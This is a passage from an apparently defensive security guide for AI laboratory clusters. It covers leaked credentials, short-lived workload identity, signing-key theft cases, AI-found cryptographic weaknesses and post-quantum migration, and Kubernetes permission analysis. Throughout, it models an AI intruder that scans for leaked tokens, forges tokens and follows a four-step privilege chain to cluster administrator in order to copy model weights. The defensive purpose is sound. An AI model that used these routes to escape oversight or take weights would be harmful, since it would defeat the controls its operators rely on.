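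Replacing long-lived keys in an emergency also takes a lot of work. The *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) counts 226 self-service account requests in April, 2,476 in May and 1,633 in June, and attributes the rise to the emergency reset.

An AI intruder could follow every entry in every user's SSH files at the same time. In 2020, the defenders coordinated by email, and Bath's incident messages landed in spam folders.

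### How many credentials leak, and for how long they work

Attackers can often get credentials without breaking in anywhere, because developers publish them by accident. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of the problem. It examined GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new secrets appearing every day.

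GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, up 34% in a year. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it has a reason to present the trend as alarming. By its own figures, public commits rose by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. It also reports twice as many leaked secrets in AI-assisted commits.

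Counts of this kind depend on how the scanner recognises a secret. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a university study of 10 million websites, found about 2 million candidate credentials for 14 services. The researchers tested each one with a harmless request to its service, and only 1,748 worked. Nearly all the false alarms came from the scanner's loose pattern for GitHub tokens. The share that worked was much higher for services whose credentials have a distinctive format, at 42% for the payment company Stripe and 51% for the chat service Slack.

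Those 1,748 credentials included 119 GitHub tokens, which together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. A single token gave access to 3,496. One bank that regulators classify as important to the global financial system had published cloud credentials that gave full control over several services, including its secrets store.

Most of the exposed credentials were in JavaScript, the code websites send to visitors' browsers, and 62% of those were in bundles assembled by build tools. A developer can therefore keep a secret out of the source code and still publish it if the build system inserts it later. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) studies this route and cites a December 2025 count by Intruder, a security company, of about 42,000 exposed tokens in 5 million web applications. Intruder looked for 334 types of secret, which partly explains why its total is so much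 higher than that of Demir and colleagues. Cluster operators should scan build outputs, such as container images and published datasets, as well as source code.

Leaked credentials also keep working for a long time. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. At that rate of decline, about half of those still working in 2026 would still work in the early 2030s. Demir and colleagues found that the credentials in their study had been public for 12 months on average. The typical leak may be shorter, because a survey taken at one moment catches more long exposures than short ones, though many of the exposures they measured had not yet ended.

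Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations, and within two weeks the number of exposed credentials fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. But the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the credential from the page without revoking it, so anyone with an old copy could still use it. After almost six months, 660 still worked, and the number on public pages had risen again to 1,019, probably because later builds had republished them. AI agents used exposed tokens in a real intrusion in July 2026.

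### From stored secrets to workload identity

The weakest way to give a program an identity is to put a long-lived shared secret in a configuration file. Every copy of the program uses the same secret, so administrators cannot tell the copies apart in the logs, and changing it means finding every place somebody pasted it.

Fetching the secret from a secrets store is better. The store keeps one copy, records who asked for it and can replace it on a schedule. But the program must authenticate to the store, and if it does so with another password in a file, the operator still has to protect that password. The program can also leak a long-lived secret after fetching it.

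The strongest choice is to issue each workload a short-lived identity based on what it is and where it runs, so it needs no stored secret. SPIFFE is an open standard for this, and its best-known implementation, SPIRE, works roughly as follows.

1. A small agent program (not an AI agent) on each worker proves the machine's identity to a central server, for instance with a key in the worker's security chip.
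2. When the data loader starts, it contacts the agent through a connection that exists only on that machine. It presents no password.
3. The agent asks the kernel which process is calling, then looks up its user ID, container and service account.
4. If these match a rule that the operator has registered, the agent gives the data loader a private key and a certificate in the name of, say, lab.example/training/data-loader.
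5. The agent replaces the certificate before it expires, by default after an hour.

The server should give each agent only the identities of workloads that belong on its machine. An intruder who gains root on one worker can then impersonate only the programs there, which is a large improvement on Slurm's shared key.

Federated cloud identity extends the idea to outside services. Suppose the data loader needs files from a commercial cloud. Kubernetes issues it a JWT whose audience is the cloud's token service. The cloud verifies the signature with the cluster's public key, checks the issuer and subject against a rule the operator has set, and returns a credential that lasts perhaps an hour. The operator doesn't have to store a cloud key in the cluster. The rule needs care, especially when the issuer is a public build service that signs tokens for all its customers, because a rule that checks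 only the issuer would let any of them in.

### A year or an hour

Suppose somebody accidentally publishes a bearer token at a random point in its life. One attacker searches the public web once a week. Another runs AI agents that search continuously and find the token within a minute. We can easily calculate the chance that the token still works when each attacker finds it, and the average time it has left at that point.

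| | Token valid for a year | Token valid for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly search | 99% chance, about 6 months left | 0.3% chance, 20 minutes left |
| Continuous search | nearly 100% chance, about 6 months left | 98% chance, 30 minutes left |

A short lifetime protects a token almost completely against an attacker who searches for leaked tokens once a week. An hour-long token has 30 minutes left on average when it leaks, and the chance that a weekly search falls within that time is 0.5/168, or about one in 336. An attacker who searches continuously misses the token only if it leaks in its last minute, a one in 60 chance. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes would still give that attacker an 80% chance of finding the token before it expires.

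The short lifetime cuts the time for misuse from six months to half an hour. That would frustrate most human intruders, but half an hour is enough to copy 2.25 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. This is about the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights at two bytes per parameter. An operator who expects intruders to search continuously for leaked tokens should therefore also bind tokens to private keys, so that a published token is useless even if someone finds it immediately. Short lifetimes still help greatly when tokens take longer to leak. If a log file becomes public the day after a job ran, every hour-long token in it has already expired.

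### An intruder who stays on the machine

Neither short lifetimes nor binding stops an intruder who controls the running program. SPIRE's agent identifies a program using information from the kernel, and that information is the same for the data loader and for malicious code running inside it. The malicious code therefore receives a new certificate every hour for as long as it stays there. Kubernetes likewise replaces the token in a pod's file system before the old one expires. A key in a security chip limits the intruder to that machine, but the chip will sign for any code that has permission to use it.

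Hour-long credentials help once the operator has removed the intruder, because any copies stop working within the hour, with no need for a reset like ARCHER's. A refresh token can undo this benefit. It is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, and a thief who copies it can keep exchanging it from elsewhere unless it is bound or the operator revokes it. Permission to create credentials can also undo the benefit. An intruder with one hour's access to an identity that can issue API keys or add SSH keys can leave with a credential that lasts for years, so operators should withhold that permission from ordinary workloads.

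## Protecting the signing keys and the cryptography beneath them

An intruder who obtains the identity provider's signing key can impersonate any employee or program, even if every employee logs in with a hardware key and every program has a certificate that expires after an hour.

An intruder who copies the signing key of id.lab.example can write and sign a token that names an administrator as the subject, with the right audience and an expiry time an hour away. The storage service checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and all four are correct. A signature depends only on the key and the message, so it doesn't show which machine produced it. The administrator's hardware key doesn't help, because the identity provider asks for it before issuing a token, and the intruder bypassed the identity provider. If the storage service also requires a claim that the user logged in with a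 hardware key, the intruder can include that claim in the token.

An intruder without the signing key can get the same result by tricking the issuer into signing a false statement, or by finding a service that accepts statements it should reject. Attackers used forged administrator tokens again in 2026, but the best-documented cases are older.

### SolarWinds: a signing key on an ordinary server

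In 2020 intruders hid a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the intruders broke further into the networks of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

Many large organisations ran their own identity provider, Microsoft's AD FS, which confirmed their staff's identities to cloud services. It used SAML, an older format for signed statements about users. By default, AD FS kept its signing key in a database on an ordinary server. The key was encrypted, but the server had to decrypt it to use it, so an intruder with administrator rights there could decrypt it too. At some victim organisations, the intruders took the key and signed their own SAML tokens to access cloud email. The security company CyberArk had described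 this technique in 2017 and called it Golden SAML.

The main failure was that software could read the key. The forgeries were also hard to notice, because the cloud service recorded a normal login, and AD FS had no record of the token because it had not issued it. Defenders could find the forgeries only by comparing the two logs for logins without a matching token. Victims then had to replace the signing key twice in quick succession, because the old key could remain valid after the first replacement.

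### Microsoft's 2016 key

*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2024) examines how a group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group forged authentication tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

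Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and after one replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them. Staff received no alert that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place, and the developers of its mail service wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts each key was valid for.

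Either retiring the key on time or rejecting consumer keys for business mail would alone have kept the group out of government mailboxes. How the group got the key remains unknown. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written. The alert used a detailed mail-access log that Microsoft sold at the time only with its more expensive licences.

### Entra ID's actor tokens

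Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider for organisations, and each customer has a separate section of it called a tenant. In July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have let someone with one tenant act as an administrator in almost any other. He reported it to Microsoft and published the details that September.

Some Microsoft services used undocumented credentials, called actor tokens, to make requests on a user's behalf. Microsoft signed the actor token, but not the part of the request that named the user. An old API accepted these requests without checking that the actor token and the user belonged to the same tenant.

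Microsoft's genuine key had signed a genuine token, but the receiving service failed to validate it strictly, so an attacker didn't need to steal a key. Actor tokens also lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. Customers had no log of the tokens being issued or of what someone read through the old interface. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and said it had found no sign of abuse, but customers couldn't check for abuse themselves.

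### What a hardware security module protects

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them on request, but never releases them in readable form. The identity provider sends the module a hash of each new token, and the module returns a signature. Keeping the signing key in such a module would have prevented the key theft in the SolarWinds campaign. Kubernetes usually keeps its signing key for service accounts in an ordinary file, though recent versions can leave the signing to an outside program that uses a module.

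The module cannot distinguish a legitimate token from a forged one, because it receives only a hash. An intruder who controls the identity provider can therefore have it sign anything, including tokens to use after being removed. At 1,000 signatures a second, the module would take 88 seconds to sign 87,600 tokens, enough for the intruder to have an hour-long token for each of ten administrators for every hour of the coming year. Each token can carry a future start time, so it will look newly issued when the intruder uses it. An operator who removes an intruder from the identity provider must therefore also replace the signing key, even though nobody could have copied it.

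A better design puts a small signing program on a separate machine between the identity provider and the module. The program reads the claims, refuses to sign tokens that last more than an hour, and limits how many tokens it issues. For an administrator's token, it can also require the signature from the administrator's hardware key and check that signature itself. An intruder on the web server that handles logins could no longer create administrator tokens at will. It would need to compromise the signing program, which can be small enough to test thoroughly, or get an administrator to touch their hardware key.

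### Separate issuers, short-lived keys and a log of every token

An operator can limit what an intruder can do with one stolen signing key by using separate keys for different purposes. The issuer for sandboxes where AI agents run should have a different key from the issuer for staff, and test systems should have keys that production systems reject. This works only if every service that receives a credential checks that the key that signed it is allowed to sign for the identity it names, which Microsoft's mail service failed to do.

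Replacing signing keys frequently makes old stolen copies useless. The operator first publishes the new public key, waits until every service has fetched it, and only then starts signing with the new private key. Once the last token signed with the old key has expired, the operator removes the old public key. If tokens last an hour, software can do this every day. The process should be automated because Microsoft's manual version was risky enough that staff stopped using it. Daily replacement would stop an intruder who has last month's key, but not one who can still copy each new key.

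A log can reveal forged tokens that pass every other check. The identity provider gives each token a unique number and records it, and each service reports the numbers it accepts. If a service accepts a number that the provider never recorded, the token was forged. If a cluster issues 100,000 tokens an hour and each record takes 200 bytes, the log grows by less than half a gigabyte a day. The comparison has to run continuously, since a daily one would give an AI intruder hours to copy data. The log must be on a machine where the identity provider can add records but not edit them. The log won't expose an intruder who tricks the provider into issuing a token, because the provider will have recorded that token. If the module keeps its own count of signatures, comparing that count with the log can reveal signatures that the provider didn't record.

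### Can an AI break the mathematics?

A hardware module hides the private key, but the identity provider publishes the matching public key so that services can verify tokens. Anyone who could compute the private key from the public one could forge tokens without entering the network. In 2026 AI systems made progress on such problems, although most of the published results concern cryptography that clusters don't use.

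Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, working with one researcher, for about $100,000. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack makes recovering a key 67 million times easier for HAWK-256, a small version, by cutting the work from 2^64 steps to 2^38. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108, which is still out of reach because a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would need about ten million years. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No production system was at risk, but experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

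RSA, the oldest signature scheme still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents guided by human experts found a way around older signature protections and a weakness related to factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Clusters should have dropped keys of this size long ago, and most use at least 2,048 bits.

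The factoring record, set at 829 bits in 2020, has also been broken twice. The 862-bit challenge number RSA-260 was factored in 2026, and RSA-896, which has 896 bits, was factored 16 days later with Claude's help. By the usual formula for the work required by the number field sieve, long the best general method, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard. These records therefore threaten old keys much more than current ones, unless someone finds a better method.

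### The lattice papers

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other family in common use. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum replacements, which run on ordinary computers. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on an encryption key, and ML-DSA makes signatures. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster but might give an attacker something to exploit.

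On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The main one gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n, the algorithm's running time is n^O(log n), which grows far more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a review by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results two weeks before publication.

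But the standards keep n at 256 and add security by increasing k, which also increases the computation needed for the new attack. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Other results in the papers strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards.

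CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old schemes with far fewer resources. It advises choosing the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

### The undisclosed weakness

US agencies issued a more urgent warning on 2 December, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. British officials also confirmed the discovery, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography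 Advisory*. Britain's cybersecurity agency called for urgent action too, but kept its existing timetable, which says organisations with high-value data should finish the most important work by the start of 2031.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

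Outsiders have had to infer the target. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger than 256 bits, but still allowed RSA as a stopgap. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. These include P-256, which is common in certificates and hardware keys, and Curve25519, the basis of Ed25519 signatures. Breaking a 256-bit curve was expected to take about 2^128 steps.

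Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objected that the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves, so its list might not reflect a new attack. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, then accepted that this supported Valsorda's reading. He found that about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on a P-256 authority. Google's own authority accounts for roughly two-thirds of those certificates, so the rule creates the most work for Google itself.

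It is much less clear how weak P-256 has become. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Chrome rejects 1024-bit RSA but still trusts certificate authorities with 2048-bit RSA keys, and still accepts P-256 in a website's own certificate. He infers that the strength of P-256 may now lie somewhere between those of the two RSA key sizes. By the sieve formula, the computation needed to break a key varies by a factor of about a billion across that range. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters, in a story AsiaOne published as *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), that nothing so far suggests the browser makers believe P-256 can be broken in practice today.

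RSA may not be safe either. Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare and received a briefing, told readers to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A cluster operator should treat 256-bit curves as weakened and RSA as only a temporary alternative.

### What clusters use today

If the suspicion about 256-bit curves is right, it affects many of the strongest controls in a modern cluster.

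| Part of the cluster | Usual cryptography | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hardware keys | P-256 signatures | Under suspicion |
| SSH keys | Ed25519 or RSA signatures | Ed25519 under suspicion, large RSA keys a stopgap |
| SPIRE certificates for programs | P-256 signatures by default | Under suspicion |
| Signed tokens | RSA or P-256 signatures | P-256 under suspicion, large RSA keys a stopgap |
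| Encrypted connections | Curve25519, increasingly combined with ML-KEM | Curve25519 alone under suspicion, the combination sound |
| Slurm's shared key and most Kerberos tickets | Secret keys shared in advance | No known practical attack |

Slurm and Kerberos are less exposed to attacks on public-key cryptography because they mostly use ciphers and hashes with shared secrets. Anthropic's July post also describes an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, but only on a version with some of its rounds removed. An intruder can still easily steal Slurm's shared key from a worker node.

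If an attack on the cryptography became practical, a thief who had copied the login database could compute the private key inside every employee's hardware key. Many hardware keys cannot receive new firmware, so the laboratory would have to buy and register replacements for every employee.

The security chips in servers raise a similar problem. Garrett says that most chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. He estimates that physically extracting a key from a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, and argues that if breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong key on disk. The argument is stronger against an AI intruder on the network, because it cannot physically open the chip. Using 2048-bit RSA in the chip avoids the suspect P-256 curve, but its slower signatures may become a bottleneck for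 programs that authenticate constantly.

### Future logins and recorded traffic

An attacker that learns how to break a signature scheme can forge logins from then on, but not retroactively, and only to services that still accept the scheme. Signatures on software need more care, because a machine may verify an old program's signature again each time it starts.

Breaking an encryption method can also expose data sent years earlier. Two machines that open an encrypted connection usually exchange fresh public values and compute a shared secret from them. An attacker can record this exchange and the encrypted data, then keep both until a method for recovering the secret appears. Replacing keys later doesn't protect data that has already been recorded. If the laboratory sent model weights to another site over such a connection, an attacker who recorded it may eventually be able to read them.

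Recorded traffic also contains passwords and API keys. Many of these go unchanged for years, so a recording from 2026 might yield working credentials in 2030.

For these reasons Valsorda recommends fixing encryption first. The quickest fix is a hybrid exchange, in which the machines agree on one secret with Curve25519 and another with ML-KEM, then derive the encryption key from both. An attacker who breaks only one of the two algorithms cannot compute the key. Google recommends this for web servers, and the NSA, which used to discourage hybrids, now allows it. Recent versions of OpenSSH use a hybrid by default, but a connection with an old client or server may fall back to an elliptic-curve exchange alone.

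### Replacing a root key

Certificates depend on a chain of signatures. A root key signs the certificates of issuing authorities, which sign the certificates of servers and programs. Every machine that checks certificates has a list of trusted roots. Anyone who can forge signatures under a listed root can impersonate any server or program to that machine.

Chrome's new rule doesn't apply to private authorities that an organisation has added itself, so it won't force a laboratory to replace the root inside its cluster. The operator has to do that in roughly this order:

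1. Find everything that trusts the old root, including container images, storage controllers and programs with their own list of roots.
2. Create the new root key in a hardware module that stays offline, with several people present.
3. Add the new root to every machine's list and leave the old one in place, so that nothing stops working.
4. Set up new issuing authorities under the new root, and move servers and programs to certificates from them.
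5. Remove the old root from every list.

Nearly all the protection against forgery comes from the last step, removing the old root from each machine's list of trusted roots. Hurst points out that a machine that trusts both roots remains vulnerable to certificates forged under the old one. If an operator removes the old root from 99.9% of 10,000 workers, ten still accept forgeries, and an AI intruder can test all 10,000 in minutes. Removing it from a storage server matters even more than from a worker, because a forged certificate accepted there could give access to every checkpoint.

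Valsorda advises private authorities to move to ML-DSA or, if they can't yet, to 3072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384. For SSH he recommends the new keys in OpenSSH 10.6 that combine ML-DSA with Ed25519. Signed tokens may need more engineering because ML-DSA signatures are much larger. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, whereas an ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes at the lowest security level and 4,627 at the highest. In a token's text encoding, the largest signature takes about 6,170 characters, and many web servers reject a request header longer than about 8,000. If an operator follows CIRG's advice to choose the highest level, logins may therefore fail until someone raises the limit.

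A server's chips may contain the root public key that verifies its startup software, and the NSA warns that equipment bought without post-quantum protection could need replacing later. Hurst suggests that buyers first ask vendors to demonstrate how to change the algorithm. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls the ability to make such changes without interrupting operations "crypto agility". A laboratory can test its own crypto agility by running part of the cluster on a second chain of certificates and switching between the two chains.

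According to Matishak and Martin, a US order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum encryption and until 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures on them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. An AI laboratory with weights to protect should plan to migrate on the same schedule.

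## Deciding what each identity may do

Even the strongest login establishes only who is making a request. Suppose an intruder has taken over a researcher's notebook, a web page for running code on the cluster. The notebook's credential is genuine, so it passes every check. How much damage the intruder can do then depends on what the operator has authorized the notebook to do, and on what those permissions allow when combined with everyone else's.

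### Storing the access matrix

The table M that Anderson's reference monitor consults is an access matrix. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described it in general form. A small piece of a laboratory's matrix might look like this:

| | Checkpoints | Training data | Package mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| trainer | read, write | read | fetch |
| evaluator | read | | fetch |
| backup | read | read | |

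Lampson's matrix also includes rules for changing its entries. A subject that owns an object can add rights anywhere in that object's column. Other holders can pass on a right only if it carries a copy flag, so an owner can omit the flag when giving a half-tested program access to a file, which prevents the program from passing that access on.

A laboratory with 2,000 identities and a million files would need a matrix of two billion cells, nearly all of them empty, so real systems store it more compactly. An access list stores one column of the matrix, which records who may do what to a single object. The operator can easily see who has access to the checkpoints, and can revoke someone's access by deleting a line. A capability stores one entry of a row as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and a right to it. The signed links that cloud storage services issue for single files work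 this way. An operator can easily see what a given set of capabilities allows its holder to reach, but will find it hard to identify everyone who holds a capability for the checkpoints.

A role is a named set of permissions. In Kubernetes, a role lists permitted actions on types of object, and a binding grants the role to a user, group or service account, either throughout the cluster or in one namespace (a named partition of the cluster). If 500 researchers share a role, the operator can change all their permissions with one edit. But Kubernetes roles are coarse because, as *KubeFence* (2025) points out, they do not take account of the contents of a request. Someone who may create pods can therefore use every pod feature unless an admission controller rejects the request. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns against wildcards, which also grant access to types of object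 added later.

An attribute rule allows or denies a request based on facts about it, for example "allow a job to read a checkpoint if both belong to the same project". One rule can cover thousands of future jobs, but anyone who can edit the attributes can change the decision. In Kubernetes, a user with permission to modify a namespace may be able to relabel it so that a looser security policy applies to its pods.

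### Least privilege, in principle and in practice

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that security engineers still teach, including least privilege. This principle limits the damage from a compromised program and shortens the list of programs that an investigator has to examine after a misuse.

Another was complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. Anderson had asked for much the same, but Saltzer and Schroeder added that the checks must also cover startup, recovery and maintenance, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. A token that lists its holder's groups is such a shortcut. If the operator removes someone from a group at 9:05, a service that relies on a one-hour token issued at 9:00 may keep accepting the old membership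 until 10:00. Kubernetes also has a built-in exception to complete mediation. Members of the system:masters group bypass every role check, even if an operator deletes their role bindings.

Several teams have measured how far common software falls short of least privilege. In *Take Over the Whole Cluster* (2023), Yang, Shen and colleagues examined all 153 projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and many of its add-ons. They found that 51 had excessive permissions that could help an intruder on one worker take over the cluster. The Kubernetes services of the four largest cloud companies had the same problem. In *EPScan* (2025), Gu, Tan and colleagues compared the permissions that 108 applications request with what their code actually does. They found that 50 had unneeded permissions that an intruder could exploit by controlling only one pod.

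*KubeKeeper* (Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis) scanned the configuration files of 498 applications and found that 202 had excessive permissions that could expose secrets such as passwords and tokens. These included 1,866 permissions that gave access to secrets directly and 3,068 that gave it indirectly, through control over which workloads run and where. An administrator who reviewed only the permissions that mention secrets would therefore miss about 62% of the excessive permissions.

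These studies are not fully independent because their samples overlap. They describe applications' default settings, which a careful operator can tighten. For cloud accounts in general, Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) reports that 99% of users, roles, services and resources had excessive permissions. The company sells security products, and its figure counts any excess without measuring how much of it is dangerous.

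An operator can find surplus permissions by analysing the code, as Gu and colleagues did, or by checking the logs for permissions that nobody has used. Checking logs is easier, but it can make a rarely needed permission look surplus. A backup program, for example, may use its permission to overwrite the database only once in three years, to restore lost data. Moving such permissions to a separate identity that stays disabled until needed is safer than deleting them or leaving them active.

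### The safety question

A cell shows what an identity may do now. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a harder question: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" O'Hara may have no right to the file but be able to edit its access list, or the list of people who can edit that list, and so on.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made the question precise. They described a system as an access matrix plus a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a list of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. One command might be:

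if own ∈ M[s, f], then add read to M[t, f]

This lets the owner s of a file f give any subject t permission to read it. The matrix is unsafe for a right r if some sequence of commands can put r into a cell that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system and every starting matrix.

In their proof, Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. A fixed table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

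1. Each tape cell becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself.
3. If the head is on that cell and the machine is in state q, the subject also has a right called q over itself.
4. Each line of the machine's table becomes a command. Suppose the line is "in state q, reading X: write Y, move left, enter state p". The command tests for q and X on a subject, replaces X with Y, deletes q and gives p to the subject on the left.
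5. If the head moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

The right named after the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects its main result. They also proved that the question remains undecidable when it concerns one particular right, subject and object, as the question about O'Hara does.

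### Systems whose safety a program can decide

The question is decidable if no command can create anything, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states and a program could in principle try them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that this may still take impractically long. The question is also decidable if each command has only one step, but few real systems meet this restriction because it prevents any command from both creating a file and making somebody its owner.

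The take-grant model is more useful. It represents the system as a graph, in which an arrow from x to y is labelled with x's rights over y. If x has the right "take" over y, x can copy any right that y has. If x has "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has. Subjects can also give up their own rights and create any number of new nodes. Even so, according to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, a program can decide whether x could ever gain a given right over y in time proportional to the size of the graph. Subjects linked by take or grant arrows form an "island" in which any of them can obtain whatever another has, so the program only has to look for suitable connections between islands. This analysis assumes that the subjects cooperate, which is appropriate for accounts controlled by a single intruder.

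The undecidability result means that no tool can give the right answer for every permission system, but a tool that may err on the side of caution can still give an operator a useful answer about one cluster. It can ignore every deletion of a right and treat all identities created later as one. Commands test only whether rights are present, so these simplifications may introduce false routes to a right but cannot hide a real one. The tool then applies every command repeatedly until no new rights appear. With 500 identities, 2,000 objects and ten kinds of right, the matrix has 10 million possible entries, and each is added at most once, so the process must end. If the forbidden right has not appeared by then, it never can under those rules. If it has, an engineer has to check whether the route is real.

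Kubernetes normally prevents users from creating a role with more rights than they have. Two permissions, "escalate" and "bind", override this, so the operator should know exactly who holds them. Permissions are hardest to analyze when custom programs edit them according to their own logic, so a cluster should have as few such programs as possible.

### Five harmless grants

The table shows five example service accounts in a cluster that bans pods with special access to the machine they run on. Each account has one grant, for an ordinary reason. The last column follows from the risks listed in the Kubernetes documentation.

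| Account (namespace) | Grant | Reason for it | What it also allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| notebook (research) | Create pods in research | Start training jobs | Run code as any account in research |
| expiry-checker (research) | List secrets in build | Warn about old credentials | Read those secrets, including release-bot's token |
| image-warmer (research) | Create pods in build | Load large containers in advance | Run code as any account in build |
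| release-bot (build) | Create pods in platform | Update the cluster's services | Run code as any account in platform |
| tenant-setup (platform) | Bind any role to any account | Give new teams their standard role | Make any account cluster administrator |

The identities form a graph, with an arrow from u to v whenever u's permissions are enough to act as v. The notebook can become cluster administrator if the graph contains a path from one to the other, which a breadth-first search can check quickly. Starting from notebook, the search first reaches expiry-checker and image-warmer. Both lead to release-bot, which leads to tenant-setup and then to cluster administrator. An intruder in the notebook can therefore take over the cluster in four steps without exploiting any software flaw.

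Removing only expiry-checker's grant or only image-warmer's would not help, because the intruder could still use the other route. Removing the notebook's grant would cut both routes but stop researchers from starting jobs. The best single change is to remove tenant-setup's permission to bind any role other than the standard one for new teams. The account can still do its work, and a repeated search finds no route beyond tenant-setup. The intruder could still reach the other four accounts, so the operator should next move expiry-checker and image-warmer out of the namespace where notebooks create pods.

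Yang and colleagues found such a chain in KubeVirt, a widely used program for running virtual machines on Kubernetes. One of its components ran on every worker and could change the settings of all the other workers. An intruder on one worker could use it to move a second component there. That second component could read every secret in the cluster, including an administrator's token. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, described two settings in Google's Kubernetes service that together could give an intruder control of a cluster. Google fixed both in December 2023.

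Some escalations need two permissions at once, so simple arrows cannot represent them. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives an example from Amazon's cloud. One permission lets a user start a virtual machine, and another lets them assign a role to it. Someone with both can start a machine whose role is more powerful than their own. The search therefore has to track everything the intruder has gained so far and test each combination.

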